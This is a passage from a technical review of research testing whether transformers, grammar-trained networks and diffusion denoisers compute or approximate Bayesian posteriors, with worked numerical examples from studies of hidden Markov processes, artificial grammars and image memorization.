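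At this setting, a single A raises the probability of state A from 0.333 to 0.600, a shift of 0.267. An A one step earlier adds 0.55 times as much, or 0.147. After two As, the constrained belief in state A is 0.747, close to the exact posterior of 0.735. The approximation gets worse over a long run of As, where it approaches 0.926 while the exact posterior approaches 0.818. Bayes' rule moves a belief less when new evidence agrees with what the observer already expects, but in a plain sum, each observation's contribution doesn't depend on the others. The sum can even exceed 1, which no probability can, and with the settings from 2024, two As in a row would give 1.29.

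Piotrowski and colleagues trained transformers with one attention layer followed by one multilayer perceptron. They compared the activations after attention with the constrained belief, and the activations after the perceptron with the exact belief. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. This method does not use the target beliefs, so its results cannot be fitted to them as a probe's can. The activations formed one fractal after attention and a different one after the perceptron, which closely resembled the constrained and exact belief patterns, respectively.

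The theory also predicts details of the attention layer:

- The attention that one position pays to another should depend on the distance between them and hardly at all on the symbols. At m = 0.15 it should fall by a factor of 0.55 with each step back.
- The vectors that the attention head adds to the residual stream should point in three directions, one for each symbol, toward the corners of the triangle.

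Both predictions held in the trained networks, except that the embeddings for the first two positions differed in scale from what was predicted. The constrained beliefs matched the activations closely when states emitted their own symbol with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and the match gradually worsened outside that range.

The reference model also predicts, from the data alone, that the network needs more than one attention head when m is above 1/3. In that range, the factor 1 − 3m is negative, so the effect of a past observation changes sign with each step back. With m = 0.45, for example, the state stays the same only 10% of the time, so an A one step ago is evidence against being in state A now, and an A two steps ago is weak evidence for it. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head can't produce this alternating pattern. Piotrowski and colleagues found that transformers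 with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted less well. With two heads, one added contributions and the other subtracted them, and together they matched the theory.

This connects the beliefs to the weights that produce them, which is much more than showing that the beliefs can be decoded. Riechers had told Filan that he and Shai had found beliefs but no circuit for updating them, and this work partly fills that gap. But Piotrowski and colleagues did not test the effect of altering the activations, and they did not work out how the perceptron turns constrained beliefs into nearly exact ones. Their main analysis covers single-layer networks, and the conference version extends it to deeper ones, in which later layers refine the first layer's result.

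### Several hidden causes at once

Mess3 has only three hidden states. Realistic data has many hidden causes, and a posterior over all combinations of them would soon need more dimensions than any residual stream has.

When the causes are independent, a network can represent the posterior with fewer numbers. If two urn games are played side by side and each token records the colors of both balls, the pair of urns has four possible combinations. The probability of each combination is the product of the probabilities for the two urns, so two numbers are enough to specify the whole posterior. For 20 independent causes with three states each, the full posterior has about 3.5 billion dimensions, while the separate posteriors have 40 in total.

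Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which option transformers adopt. They ran five processes in parallel and combined their outputs into a single token, so the network saw one of 432 arbitrary labels at each step. Three were versions of Mess3, and the other two were Bloch Walks, whose most compact description uses a vector of three numbers that are not the probabilities of hidden states. Simplex reports that networks trained on processes of this kind represent the compact vector instead of an ordinary posterior, so "belief" is a looser term here.

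A joint representation of the five processes would vary in 242 dimensions, while a factored one, with a separate part for each process, would vary in 10. Dimensionality is usually measured by counting the directions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the activations, which would give 135 for the joint representation and 10 for the factored one. In a transformer with a 120-dimensional residual stream, the count was about 100 before training and 11 after. Results were similar with a 480-dimensional stream, which has ample room for the joint representation.

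Linear regression recovered all five beliefs. To find out whether they occupied separate parts of the residual stream, Shai and colleagues varied the output of one process while holding the other four fixed, and repeated this for each process. After training, the activations for the five processes took up a total of 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when pooled. A lot of overlap would have made the pooled number much smaller, so the five parts were nearly at right angles to each other. The token embeddings, which come before the first layer, already partly separated the processes.

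The transformers also factored their representations when each process depended on the outputs of earlier ones in a chain. This is consistent with the theory, since the processes remained independent once the tokens were known. The theory does not guarantee this independence if the tokens are noisy. For example, if the first token in the double urn game is "red, red", but there is a 20% chance that it was picked at random, the probability that the second urn is A is 0.688. Learning that the first urn is A would raise this to 0.699, because the token would then be more likely to be genuine. Storing a separate probability for each urn would therefore lose information about how the urns depend on each other.

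Shai and colleagues added noise like this to the five processes. At every noise level they tried, the activations first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With 20% noise, the activations stayed near 10 dimensions for the rest of training, but with more noise they later spread into further dimensions, which improved the predictions. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a bias toward factored representations, even when these lose information.

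The result is clearer than its explanation. As in the urn example, the links between causes may carry far less information than the causes themselves. Gradient descent tends to learn first whatever reduces the loss most, and that alone might produce the same sequence. The transformer's output layer could also contribute, because it computes its scores by addition. For independent processes, the logarithm of a token's probability is a sum with one term for each process, so a representation with separate parts suits this layer well.

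As in the original Mess3 experiment, each process's belief can be calculated from the predictions for its next output, a limitation that Shai and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence comes from regressions and measurements of dimension, with no interventions. Small recurrent networks gave similar results, but the results from larger ones were less distinct.

If the finding holds for larger models, it would help address Shai's concern that the structure of internet text is too big to fit in any residual stream. Shai says his organization has begun searching for beliefs in language models. That search would also become more practical, because researchers could look for one small part at a time.

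### Changing a belief and checking the consequences

In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) combined a probe-like analysis with a direct intervention. Their data consist of groups of three symbols, which give the values of a cause and its two effects in random order. The cause is + or − with equal probability, and each effect copies the cause's value with a fixed probability. When the effects come first, the network has to infer the cause from them.

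If the copying probability is 0.8, the probability that the cause is + is 0.8 after one + effect, 0.941 after two, and 0.5 after one + and one −. Each + effect adds 1.39 to the log-odds that the cause is +, and each − effect subtracts the same amount.

Mohammadpour and Franke used three contexts, each with its own six symbols and a copying probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. In one context, they removed the cause from training whenever it came last, so the network received feedback on inferring the cause from both effects only in the other two. This tested whether the network would still give the Bayesian answer in the context without that feedback.

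Ideal-observer theory does not predict that the network would generalize, since the theory guarantees nothing about answers that training never scores. Mohammadpour and Franke still expected some generalization, because a network might represent symbols with similar roles in similar ways and then process them with the same weights.

Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 tiny transformers with 4,051 parameters each. On the held-out cases, the divergence from the exact answer was about ten times the overall average but far lower than that of a random baseline, so the transformers did generalize, though imperfectly. From each training run, the researchers kept the version of the network closest to the exact Bayesian answers on validation data from all three contexts. If those data included the held-out cases, this would favor versions that happened to generalize.

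Within each context, the symbols' embeddings have one direction that separates + from − and others that identify the cause and the two effects. Attention roughly averages the embeddings of the two symbols seen so far. Along the first direction, a + and a − average to zero, as they should, but two + symbols average to the same value as one. At this stage the network's belief therefore has only three values, for +, − and undecided, and does not reflect that two effects are stronger evidence than one.

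The final normalization step makes up the difference by dividing the residual stream by its overall size. The directions that identify the cause and effects partly cancel when attention averages two symbols, so the residual vector is shorter after two effects than after one. Dividing by a smaller number makes the + or − part larger, which brings the log-odds close to the doubling that Bayes' rule requires. In the held-out context, the vector shrinks only 67% as much as in the others, so the log-odds fall short of double, which accounts for the network's error there.

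A linear probe fitted right after the attention layer would find only part of the posterior. The rest is in the length of the activation vector, which the probe would miss, so a researcher could easily conclude that the network ignores the amount of evidence.

For the intervention, Mohammadpour and Franke added different amounts of the + versus − direction to the residual stream after the attention layer. If the network uses this direction to represent the probability that the cause is +, its predictions for the cause and for a still-unseen effect should change together. With a copying probability of 0.9, a network that predicts + for the cause with probability 0.90 should predict + for the effect with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the intervention raises the first probability to 0.99, the second should rise to 0.892.

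The predictions changed together much as Bayes' rule requires, in all three contexts and over the whole range of changes. The agreement was best where the copying probability was 0.9. This result is much harder to dismiss than a successful probe, because information that the network did not use could not have moved both predictions by the right amounts. It is the strongest evidence among these studies that a network's activations can function as a posterior and not merely contain one, although the networks were very small and the cause had only two values.

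## Networks trained on artificial grammars

Mohammadpour and Franke's data had one cause and two effects, which form a tree with a single branching point. Sentences have deeper structure. In "the dog that chased the cats sleeps", "sleeps" agrees with "dog", although "cats" is nearer. Grammars produce such long-range links by nesting phrases inside phrases. Researchers have used artificial grammars to test whether networks can infer this hidden nesting from strings of symbols.

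### Grammars as generative models

A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) builds a sentence by repeatedly replacing hidden symbols according to production rules, each of which has a probability. "Context-free" means that the choice of rule depends only on the symbol being replaced, not on the symbols around it.

For example, suppose a sentence consists of a noun phrase followed by "sleep". A noun phrase becomes "dogs" with probability 0.5, "cats" with probability 0.3, or two noun phrases joined by "near" with probability 0.2. The sentence "dogs near cats sleep" has probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03. The replacements form a tree whose leaves are the words and whose inner nodes are latent variables.

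"Dogs near cats near dogs sleep" has two possible trees, because "near dogs" could describe either "cats" or "dogs near cats". Each tree has a probability of 0.003, so the sentence has a probability of 0.006. The number of trees can grow exponentially with the length of the sentence, but the inside algorithm finds the total probability without listing them. It calculates the probability that each hidden symbol would produce each stretch of the sentence, starting with single words and combining short stretches into longer ones. The inside–outside algorithm adds a second pass that uses evidence from the rest of the sentence to give the posterior for each hidden symbol.

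### Passing messages along a tree

If the shape of the tree is known, belief propagation can do the same job more simply. Suppose a hidden root is A or B with equal probability, and each of two leaves copies it with probability 0.9, as the effects copied the cause in one of Mohammadpour and Franke's contexts. Belief propagation passes evidence from one leaf up to the root and then down to the other leaf. If the first leaf is A, the root is A with probability 0.9, and the other leaf is A with probability 0.82.

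Adding a level gives the root two hidden children, each with two leaves. Every node below the root copies its parent with probability 0.9, and an observer sees the leaves from left to right.

| Leaves seen so far | Probability that the next leaf is A |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| A | 0.82 |
| A, A | 0.75 |
| A, A, B | 0.36 |

After two As, their parent is A with probability 0.988, the root with probability 0.890, the other hidden child with probability 0.812, and the third leaf with probability 0.750. Each link weakens the evidence. If the third leaf is B, the fourth is probably B too, because they share a parent. A predictor that only counted symbols would predict A, because two of the first three leaves are A.

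These answers are exact because the graph is a tree, and the work grows only in proportion to the tree's size.

### Early evidence of parsing

By 2019, researchers had found that linear probes could recover approximate parse trees from BERT, a masked language model, which learns to fill in missing words using the words on both sides. Maudslay and Cotterell suggested in 2021 that the probes relied partly on what the words meant. To separate grammar from meaning, Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues trained models on text from a PCFG fitted to the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences with hand-drawn parse trees (*Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, 2023). They proved that the inside–outside algorithm gives the lowest possible loss on such text. Their probes recovered approximate trees from the trained models, and information correlated with the algorithm's probabilities.

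It was less clear how a model of BERT's size could run the algorithm. Zhao and colleagues' exact construction for 25-word sentences needs about 50 layers, 1,600 attention heads per layer and 80,000 dimensions, while BERT has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 768 dimensions. An approximate version that tracks only the most common hidden symbols needs just 15 heads per layer. It scored 68 at recovering the hand-drawn trees, compared with 76 for the exact algorithm. A network could therefore save a lot of capacity by parsing approximately, and a probe that finds only part of the posterior may be detecting such an approximation.

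Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, considered the English grammar too easy because a transformer with about 100,000 parameters could learn it. They designed seven harder grammars with sentences up to 729 symbols long. The hardest use only three symbols at each level, so short stretches are highly ambiguous. A standard GPT-2 trained on the most difficult grammar had a KL divergence of 0.0046 from the true distribution, and a version with relative-position attention reached 0.0004. Linear probes recovered the hidden symbols almost perfectly, although the training data did not include them.

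Attention in these networks often linked the ends of neighboring phrases, where a parsing algorithm would combine them. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that the networks use something like dynamic programming, which builds large solutions from small ones. The attention patterns resemble such an algorithm, but this doesn't show that the networks run it. Allen-Zhu and Li also chose grammars with neat levels to get clean results.

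In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) proved that a transformer can handle certain grammars with one attention block per level, plus some further feedforward layers. A grammar with six levels in which every symbol becomes three produces sentences of 729 words. For this grammar, their construction needs 6 blocks and 37 feedforward layers, while Zhao and colleagues' needs 1,457 layers because its depth depends on sentence length.

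The theorem guarantees only that the network gives almost no probability to words that cannot come next. If two words could follow with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a network that gave each 0.5 would satisfy the theorem, so it does not show that a transformer can match the posterior predictive. The construction also uses hand-set weights, and its size grows with the number of possible tree shapes, which makes it impractically large for the grammar of the Penn Treebank.

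### The Random Hierarchy Model

The Random Hierarchy Model, which Cagnetta and others introduced in 2024, is a family of simplified PCFGs. It has four settings:

- L is the number of levels below the root.
- v is the number of different symbols at each level.
- s is the number of children that each hidden symbol has.
- m is the number of equally likely rules for replacing each symbol.

A program picks the rules at random, then keeps them fixed while it generates sentences. With L = 4, v = 16, s = 2 and m = 4, every sentence has 16 tokens, and about 17 billion sentences are possible.

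Two simplifications make exact inference easy. Every sentence has the same tree shape, so belief propagation applies directly. No two hidden symbols can produce the same group of children, so a complete sentence determines every symbol above it. Uncertainty arises only when some tokens are missing, as when a network predicts the next one. In the example, only 64 of the 256 possible pairs are allowed at each level, so knowing the first token of a pair narrows the second from 16 candidates to about 4. Symbols higher in the tree can narrow the candidates further.

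Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, used this model to predict how much data a network needs. All the groups of tokens that a hidden symbol can produce have the same statistical relationship with the rest of the sentence, so a learner can discover the symbol by finding groups that correlate with a distant token in the same way. These correlations weaken with distance in the tree, and sampling noise hides the weak ones when the dataset is small. Networks should therefore learn the lowest level of the grammar first and need more data for each higher level.

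For a transformer, the number of sentences needed to learn ℓ levels should grow in proportion to

v m^(2ℓ+1) / (1 − f)

where f is the fraction of possible groups that the rules allow. In the example, each extra level takes 16 times as much data. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so whatever it learns about one pair of tokens carries over to the others, and each extra level should take only 4 times as much data. Since each level also reduces the remaining excess loss by a factor of f, a transformer should need four times as much data to halve the excess, and a convolutional network only twice as much.

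The measured learning curves followed these predictions for several values of m and v. The transformer's loss fell in steps, which were close to the exact losses of predictors that use only the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 tokens of the sentence, including the one to be predicted. A third type of network, with the local connections of a convolutional network but separate weights at each position, started out like the convolutional networks and later slowed to the transformer's rate. This supports the explanation based on shared weights. The transformers had attention layers but no multilayer perceptrons, and predicted only the last token of each sentence.

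Cagnetta and colleagues also changed parts of the hidden tree and measured the effect on the network's activations. After the network had learned a level, replacing a hidden symbol at that level substantially changed the network's final representation. Keeping the symbol but choosing a different rule for it, which changes the tokens below, had little effect. The network had apparently learned to treat different strings generated from the same hidden symbol as synonyms.

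### Networks compared with belief propagation

*How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024) compares transformers' probabilities directly with those from belief propagation. The grammar resembles the Random Hierarchy Model but has unequal rule probabilities. A setting removes the upper levels of structure by making the symbols at a chosen level independent of one another given the root.

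Transformers trained to predict either the root or a masked token gave probabilities that closely matched the exact ones. When the upper structure was missing, a sentence did not determine its root. Each training sentence still had a single root as its label, so the network had to learn the correct uncertainty from the data as a whole. A transformer trained on one version of the grammar also did as well on other versions as belief propagation that wrongly assumed the training version. As in Feder and Urbanke's tests, the network made the errors that its reference model would make.

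During training, the transformer's predictions first resembled those of belief propagation that used only the lowest levels of structure, and later those of versions that used more levels. The layers of the trained network showed a similar order. A probe on each layer could recover a token's ancestors up to about the level that matched the layer's depth, but did worse on higher ones. The probes were small nonlinear networks, which can do some of the computation themselves. But all layers had the same kind of probe and the same amount of probe training data, so the differences between layers are more informative than the accuracy of any one probe.

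### A theoretical network made of messages

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, used belief propagation to predict what each layer of a transformer should contain. They wanted to explain why a sentence and its translation have similar representations in the middle layers of multilingual language models. This similarity is one example of the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models trained on very different data converge on a shared representation of reality.

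The data come from two artificial languages based on the Random Hierarchy Model. The languages share the upper rules of the grammar, which stand for meaning, but have different lower rules and symbols, which stand for vocabulary and local syntax. A sentence and its translation have the same upper tree. In most experiments, 10% of the lower subtrees in the training sentences were replaced with their equivalents in the other language.

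To predict the next token in a grammar with four levels, belief propagation takes seven steps. Doshi and colleagues turned these steps into a theoretical network with seven layers:

1. The first three layers calculate upward messages, which summarize what the tokens so far imply about hidden symbols at higher and higher levels. Each layer keeps the earlier messages because the later steps need them.
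2. The last four layers calculate downward messages along the path to the next token. The final message is the exact probability of each possible next token.

Each message is a list of 16 numbers, one per symbol. Once the calculation has used an upward message, the theoretical network halves it at each later layer, on the assumption that there is no strong reason for a transformer to erase old information from its residual stream.

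Doshi and colleagues then trained eight-layer transformers on the same data. They fitted a linear map from each transformer layer's activations to each layer of the theoretical network and measured the error. Each transformer layer accurately predicted the messages it should contain according to the theory. The grid of errors also resembled the grid from predicting one layer of the theoretical network from another. This pattern across layers is less likely to arise by chance than a single successful probe.

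The evidence still comes from linear maps, with no intervention to show that the transformer uses the messages. X's experiments with untrained networks on hidden Markov models show why a comparison with random weights would also help. Halving old messages was chosen partly because it matched the results better than erasing them at once.

When the shape of the tree is fixed, a network can also take a shortcut by combining all the upward messages in one final step and skipping the intermediate downward messages. The shortcut gives exactly the same predictions as the full method, but translations should be most similar in the middle layers under the full method and in the next-to-last layer under the shortcut. Transformers behaved more like the shortcut when trained without mixed sentences and more like the full method when trained on enough of them.

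A third algorithm, incomplete belief propagation, describes networks trained on too little data. Doshi and colleagues assume that such a network knows the rules only up to a certain level. Above that level, the algorithm treats every combination of symbols as possible, so the messages there are uniform and carry no information. As they increased the amount of data, the transformers' loss fell through plateaus at the values calculated for one known level, then two, and so on. Translations became similar once the known levels included rules that the two languages share.

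An imperfect network can thus be close to optimal for a simpler grammar than the one that generated its data. However, the incomplete algorithm only approximates ignorance of the rules. An ideal observer unsure of the rules would also use partial evidence about them, and the transformers' translations did become similar more gradually than the algorithm predicts.

The theory also distinguishes similar geometry from shared coordinates. Even two transformers trained separately, one on each language, arranged translated sentences in similar ways. But a linear probe fitted to one language worked on the other only if a single network had been trained on enough mixed sentences. Halving the proportion of mixed sentences roughly doubled the training data needed for the probe to transfer, as the theory predicts. A probe that fails to transfer between languages may therefore miss a hidden variable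 that the network represents in both.

### Networks with a limited view

The ideal observers above can use the whole sentence so far. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws* (Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that can see only the most recent tokens. Its main example is a larger version of the A-or-B tree. Each node copies its parent's value with probability ρ and otherwise takes the value +1 or −1 at random, so the worked example corresponds to ρ = 0.8. The experiments used ρ = 0.9 and a tree with three children per node, eight levels and 6,561 leaves.

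Because the leaves all descend from one root, their values tend to agree. The variance of their sum measures how strongly they agree. Gaitonde and colleagues replaced the transformer in their calculations with the best predictor that has the same limited context. To simplify the mathematics, they had this predictor generate a whole subtree at a time. They proved that tripling the context should multiply the variance by about 3ρ², or 2.43, until the context approaches the length of the sequence. With a short context, the sum should also follow a bell curve, because distant parts of the sequence become nearly independent.

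Transformers with contexts of 16 to 2,048 tokens followed these predictions closely, although they generated one token at a time. They failed to produce coherent sequences, but an ideal predictor with the same context would have failed too. In another version, the symbols are colors and each child must differ from its parent. Transformers with short contexts almost never generated a sequence that any coloring of the hidden tree could have produced.

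A small memory can replace most of the missing context. Gaitonde and colleagues proved that it is enough to store the hidden symbols near the path from the root to the current position, which takes memory proportional to the logarithm of the sequence's length. When the training data included these symbols, transformers with only 64 tokens of context came close to the true statistics of the A-or-B tree. This shows that the hidden symbols are a useful summary of the past, but not that a network would learn to write them down without such training data.

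### How much carries over to human language

Unlike human languages, these grammars have random rules and tiny vocabularies, and their trees usually have a fixed shape. Most exclude recursion, which lets a phrase contain another phrase of the same kind to any depth. Human languages also have dependencies that no context-free grammar captures, and researchers do not know the rules of a human language in advance.

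*Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) removes two of the simplifications. In its version of the Random Hierarchy Model, a symbol can have two or three children, so a network must infer where each phrase begins and ends. Three tokens might all come from one hidden symbol, or the first two might form a phrase and the third belong to the next one. English has similar ambiguities. A reader who sees "the complex houses" may take "houses" for a noun when it is the verb.

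The networks had to identify the root of each sentence. In highly ambiguous grammars with two levels, convolutional networks reached the lowest possible loss, so exact inference is not limited to fixed trees. The amount of data that convolutional networks and transformers needed grew with the number of symbols in the way that a theory based on local correlations predicted. However, every branch had the same depth, and each training sentence was labeled with its correct root. Ordinary text has no such labels.

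Recursion seems to be harder to learn. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) reports that transformers, including large language models, struggle with deeply recursive structures. In the same experiments, transformers improved on all parts of a grammar in parallel instead of mastering simple parts first. These parts were smaller grammars within the whole, not levels of a fixed tree, so the result doesn't directly contradict the level-by-level learning in the Random Hierarchy Model. But it means that a learning order found in one kind of grammar may not apply to another.

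The link between correlations and learning is the finding with the best support outside artificial grammars. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly correlations between tokens in real text fade with distance, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. From these two measurements alone, with no fitted parameters, they predicted how fast loss falls as training data increases. Their predictions closely matched the results for GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models trained on simple stories (TinyStories) and Wikipedia articles (WikiText).

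Doshi and colleagues also used their theory to make a new prediction about existing language models. If each early layer adds more abstract information while carrying along details of the particular language, then removing the part of a layer's activations that a linear map can predict from the previous layer should make the activations for a sentence and its translation more similar. They tested this on Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, two models with about 7 billion parameters each, using English sentences from the European Parliament and their Polish and Romanian translations. Similarity increased in most layers. This supports the idea that middle layers compute abstract content shared between languages, but it does not test belief propagation, because they had no exact posterior for English or Polish to compare with the activations.

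## Image models and the optimal denoiser

Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. Nobody knows the probability distribution that photographs come from, but researchers can use Bayes' rule to calculate the best possible answer to this training task exactly from the training images alone. A network that always gave this answer could only copy its training images, so researchers have looked for a more limited Bayesian model that behaves like real networks.

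### Removing noise

To a computer, an image is a long list of numbers that record the brightness or color of each pixel. Each training step takes a clean image x and adds noise to every number:

y = x + σz

Here z is a list of independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and σ is the noise level. The network receives y and σ and estimates x. Its penalty is the squared distance between the estimate and the real x.

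Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one. As in the regression tasks, the posterior mean minimizes the average squared penalty. Here, it is the average of the possible clean images, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The optimal denoiser m(y, σ) returns this average for every noisy image y and noise level σ.

To generate a picture, a program starts from pure noise at a high σ and lowers σ step by step. Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, give the rule for changing the image as

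dy/dσ = (y − m(y, σ)) / σ

If σ halves in one step, the image moves halfway toward its denoised version. This works because, by Tweedie's formula, the direction from y to its posterior mean is also the direction in which the probability of the noisy image rises fastest. If the denoiser is optimal for some distribution of images and the steps are small enough, the procedure produces samples from that distribution.

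Many networks predict the noise z instead of the clean image. The two targets are equivalent at the optimum, because the expected noise is (y − m(y, σ))/σ, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) derives. The theory of the optimum therefore can't explain why real networks can do much better with one target than with the other. For example, *The Noise-Transmission Burden of Diffusion Network* (2026) cites experiments by Li and He in which transformers that compressed their input heavily could predict images well but not noise.

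### The exact answer for a finite training set

Suppose the training set has N images, x₁ to x_N, each with a prior probability of 1/N. The likelihood of image xᵢ is the probability that noise would have turned it into y, which falls with the squared distance between them. Bayes' rule gives each training image the posterior weight

wᵢ = exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖y − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The optimal denoiser is the weighted average of the training images:

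m(y, σ) = Σ wᵢxᵢ

The simplest case has two training images of one pixel each, with values −1 and +1. The log-odds in favor of +1 are [(y + 1)² − (y − 1)²]/2σ², which simplifies to 2y/σ². The posterior mean is the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1, which works out to

m(y, σ) = tanh(y/σ²)

At σ = 1, a noisy value of 0.5 gives +1 a posterior probability of 0.73, so the denoised value is 0.46. At σ = 0.5, the same noisy value is stronger evidence for +1, so the probability rises to 0.98 and the denoised value to 0.96.

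If the program starts from 0.5 at σ = 1 and halves σ at each step, the pixel's value goes to 0.48, 0.72, 0.86, 0.93 and so on toward 1. Every positive starting value ends at +1 and every negative one at −1. Kamb and Ganguli explain in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) that the process reinforces itself. The closer the noisy image is to a training image, the higher that image's posterior probability and the more strongly the process moves the noisy image toward it. The exact solution always ends at a training image with real pictures too.

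The exact solution copies because it is optimal for the training set rather than for the wider population of images. Suppose −1 and +1 were two draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The optimal denoiser for that distribution is y/(1 + σ²). At σ = 0.5, it maps 0.5 to 0.40, while the exact solution for the two training points maps it to 0.96. A network that output 0.40 would have a higher training loss, but it would have a lower average error on new draws and could generate new values. Nobody can calculate the optimal denoiser for the population of photographs.

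Real networks can behave either way. Dodson and colleagues trained one on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles. They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. By this test, 92.2% of the network's samples were copies. A network of the same type trained on 50,000 images produced no copies among 256 samples. The pattern resembles the one in transformers trained on few or many tasks, and the exact solution corresponds to the memorizing predictor.

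### Pixels that see only their surroundings

Kamb and Ganguli wanted a reference model for the networks that don't copy. They studied convolutional networks, where each output pixel depends only on the input pixels near it (locality), and shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount (translation symmetry). They asked what the best denoiser would be under these constraints.

When locality is the only constraint, the optimal denoiser applies Bayes' rule separately at each pixel. It compares the patch around the pixel with the patch at the same place in every training image, computes a posterior weight for each training image, and uses those weights to average the images' values for that pixel. The weights can therefore favor different training images at different pixels.

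For example, take two training images of two pixels each, (−1, −1) and (+1, +1), and a noisy image (0.5, −0.3) at σ = 0.5. The exact solution uses both pixels to estimate each one and returns (0.66, 0.66), which leads to a copy of the second training image. A denoiser that estimates each pixel from that pixel alone returns (0.96, −0.83), which leads to the new image (+1, −1).

With translation symmetry, the model also has no information about each pixel's position, so the position becomes a second latent variable. The model must compare the pixel's surroundings with patches from everywhere in every training image. With symmetry but without locality, it could only produce shifted copies of training images. Most convolutional networks surround the image with zeros, which provide information about the position of pixels near the edge. Kamb and Ganguli included this effect in their main model.

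They proved that when the process settles, every pixel has the same value as the center of the training patch that most resembles the pixel's surroundings. The result is a mosaic of training patches that agree where they overlap. Their simplest example uses 3 × 3 pixel patches and two training images, one all black and one all white. Each generated pixel must then match the majority color in the patch around it.

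In a one-dimensional version, the number of allowed patterns grows quickly with image size, even with only two training images. The pixels form a ring, and each pixel's window contains itself and its two neighbors. The rule forbids only pixels that differ from both neighbors, so a ring of six pixels allows 20 patterns and a ring of 30 allows about 1.86 million.

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory on two kinds of convolutional network, ResNets and UNets, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), CIFAR-10 and celebrity faces (CelebA). They gave each trained network and the formula the same starting noise and compared the final images pixel by pixel. With the usual zero padding, the better of the local models had a median r² between 0.89 and 0.96 for every network, while the exact solution had one between 0.41 and 0.80. For most networks, the best model combined locality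 with symmetry. The UNet trained on faces instead best matched the local model that takes each pixel's position into account, presumably because eyes and mouths are always in similar places.

The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process, each pixel depends only on a neighborhood less than about five pixels wide, so a region can turn into a leg regardless of how many legs are already there. Shared errors are stronger evidence than shared successes, as with Feder and Urbanke's scrambled tokens.

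Kamb and Ganguli chose one part of the model, the patch size, by comparing the formula with trained networks at each noise level rather than deriving it from the data. The best patch size shrinks as the noise falls, but they could not predict its value in advance.

### How much a pixel can see before it memorizes

Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, supplied a way to predict it. They consider any model in which each pixel makes a Bayesian guess about its source from a restricted view of the noisy image. Let I be the mutual information between the view and the clean image, which is the average amount by which the view reduces uncertainty about the image. In the limit of large datasets and views with many dimensions, the uncertainty that remains about which training image is the source is

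ln N − I if I is less than ln N, and 0 otherwise

With 10,000 training images, ln N is 9.2 nats. If a patch supplies 6 nats, the posterior is still spread over the equivalent of about 25 images, so the prediction for the pixel averages over them and generalizes. If a patch supplies 10 nats, it singles out one image, and the prediction is memorized from that image. The data needed to avoid memorization therefore grow exponentially with the information in a patch, not with the number of pixels in the whole image.

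Larger patches carry more information and noise destroys information, so each noise level has a critical patch width. Hunt and colleagues showed that for a broad class of images, this width grows in proportion to σ√(ln N) when the noise is high, where σ is the noise level and N is the number of images. At a fixed noise level in this range, going from 10,000 images to 100 million would widen the critical patch by only 41%.

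The best patch is usually close to the critical width. In one demonstration at σ = 1, a width of 7 worked best. A width of 5 denoised training and new images similarly poorly, while a width of 15 restored a training image well but failed on a new one. This explains why patches should shrink as the noise falls.

The theorem describes these restricted Bayesian models, not trained networks, so Hunt and colleagues separately compared the models with trained networks. They chose patch sizes by checking the formula on held-out images, without using a network, which removes the main fitted quantity in the earlier comparison. They also used more powerful networks, namely diffusion transformers and UNets with attention layers, both of which can combine information from distant parts of an image. They trained each network on 10,000 images.

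| Dataset | Transformer, 30 epochs | Transformer, 400 epochs | UNet, 30 epochs | UNet, 400 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.905 | 0.869 | 0.893 | 0.866 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.906 | 0.881 | 0.901 | 0.870 |
| MNIST | 0.899 | 0.812 | 0.847 | 0.800 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.935 | 0.918 | 0.929 | 0.916 |

The numbers are median r² between the network's images and the formula's, and an epoch is one pass through the training data. Agreement is high early in training and then declines in every case, so the local model describes these networks well only at an early stage. Hunt and colleagues note that the decline looks larger to the eye than the drop in r², because the networks go from producing patch mosaics to producing coherent objects.

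### Memorization at different noise levels

Dodson and colleagues found that even a network that copies its training images departs from the exact solution at some noise levels. They added noise to new images, denoised each one in a single step, and checked whether the result was close to one training image. At noise levels below σ = 0.3, the exact solution for 1,000 images turned almost every new image into a training image. The network trained on the same images did this most often at σ between about 1 and 5, where its rate peaked at 26%, and almost never at very low noise.

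They then swapped denoisers partway through generation. Using the network trained on 50,000 images between σ = 0.14 and σ = 8.4 cut the share of copies from 92.2% to 0%. The reverse swap raised it from 0% to 92.2%. Swaps at higher or lower noise levels made almost no difference. Because these swaps are interventions, they show that the denoiser's behavior in this middle range causes the copying.

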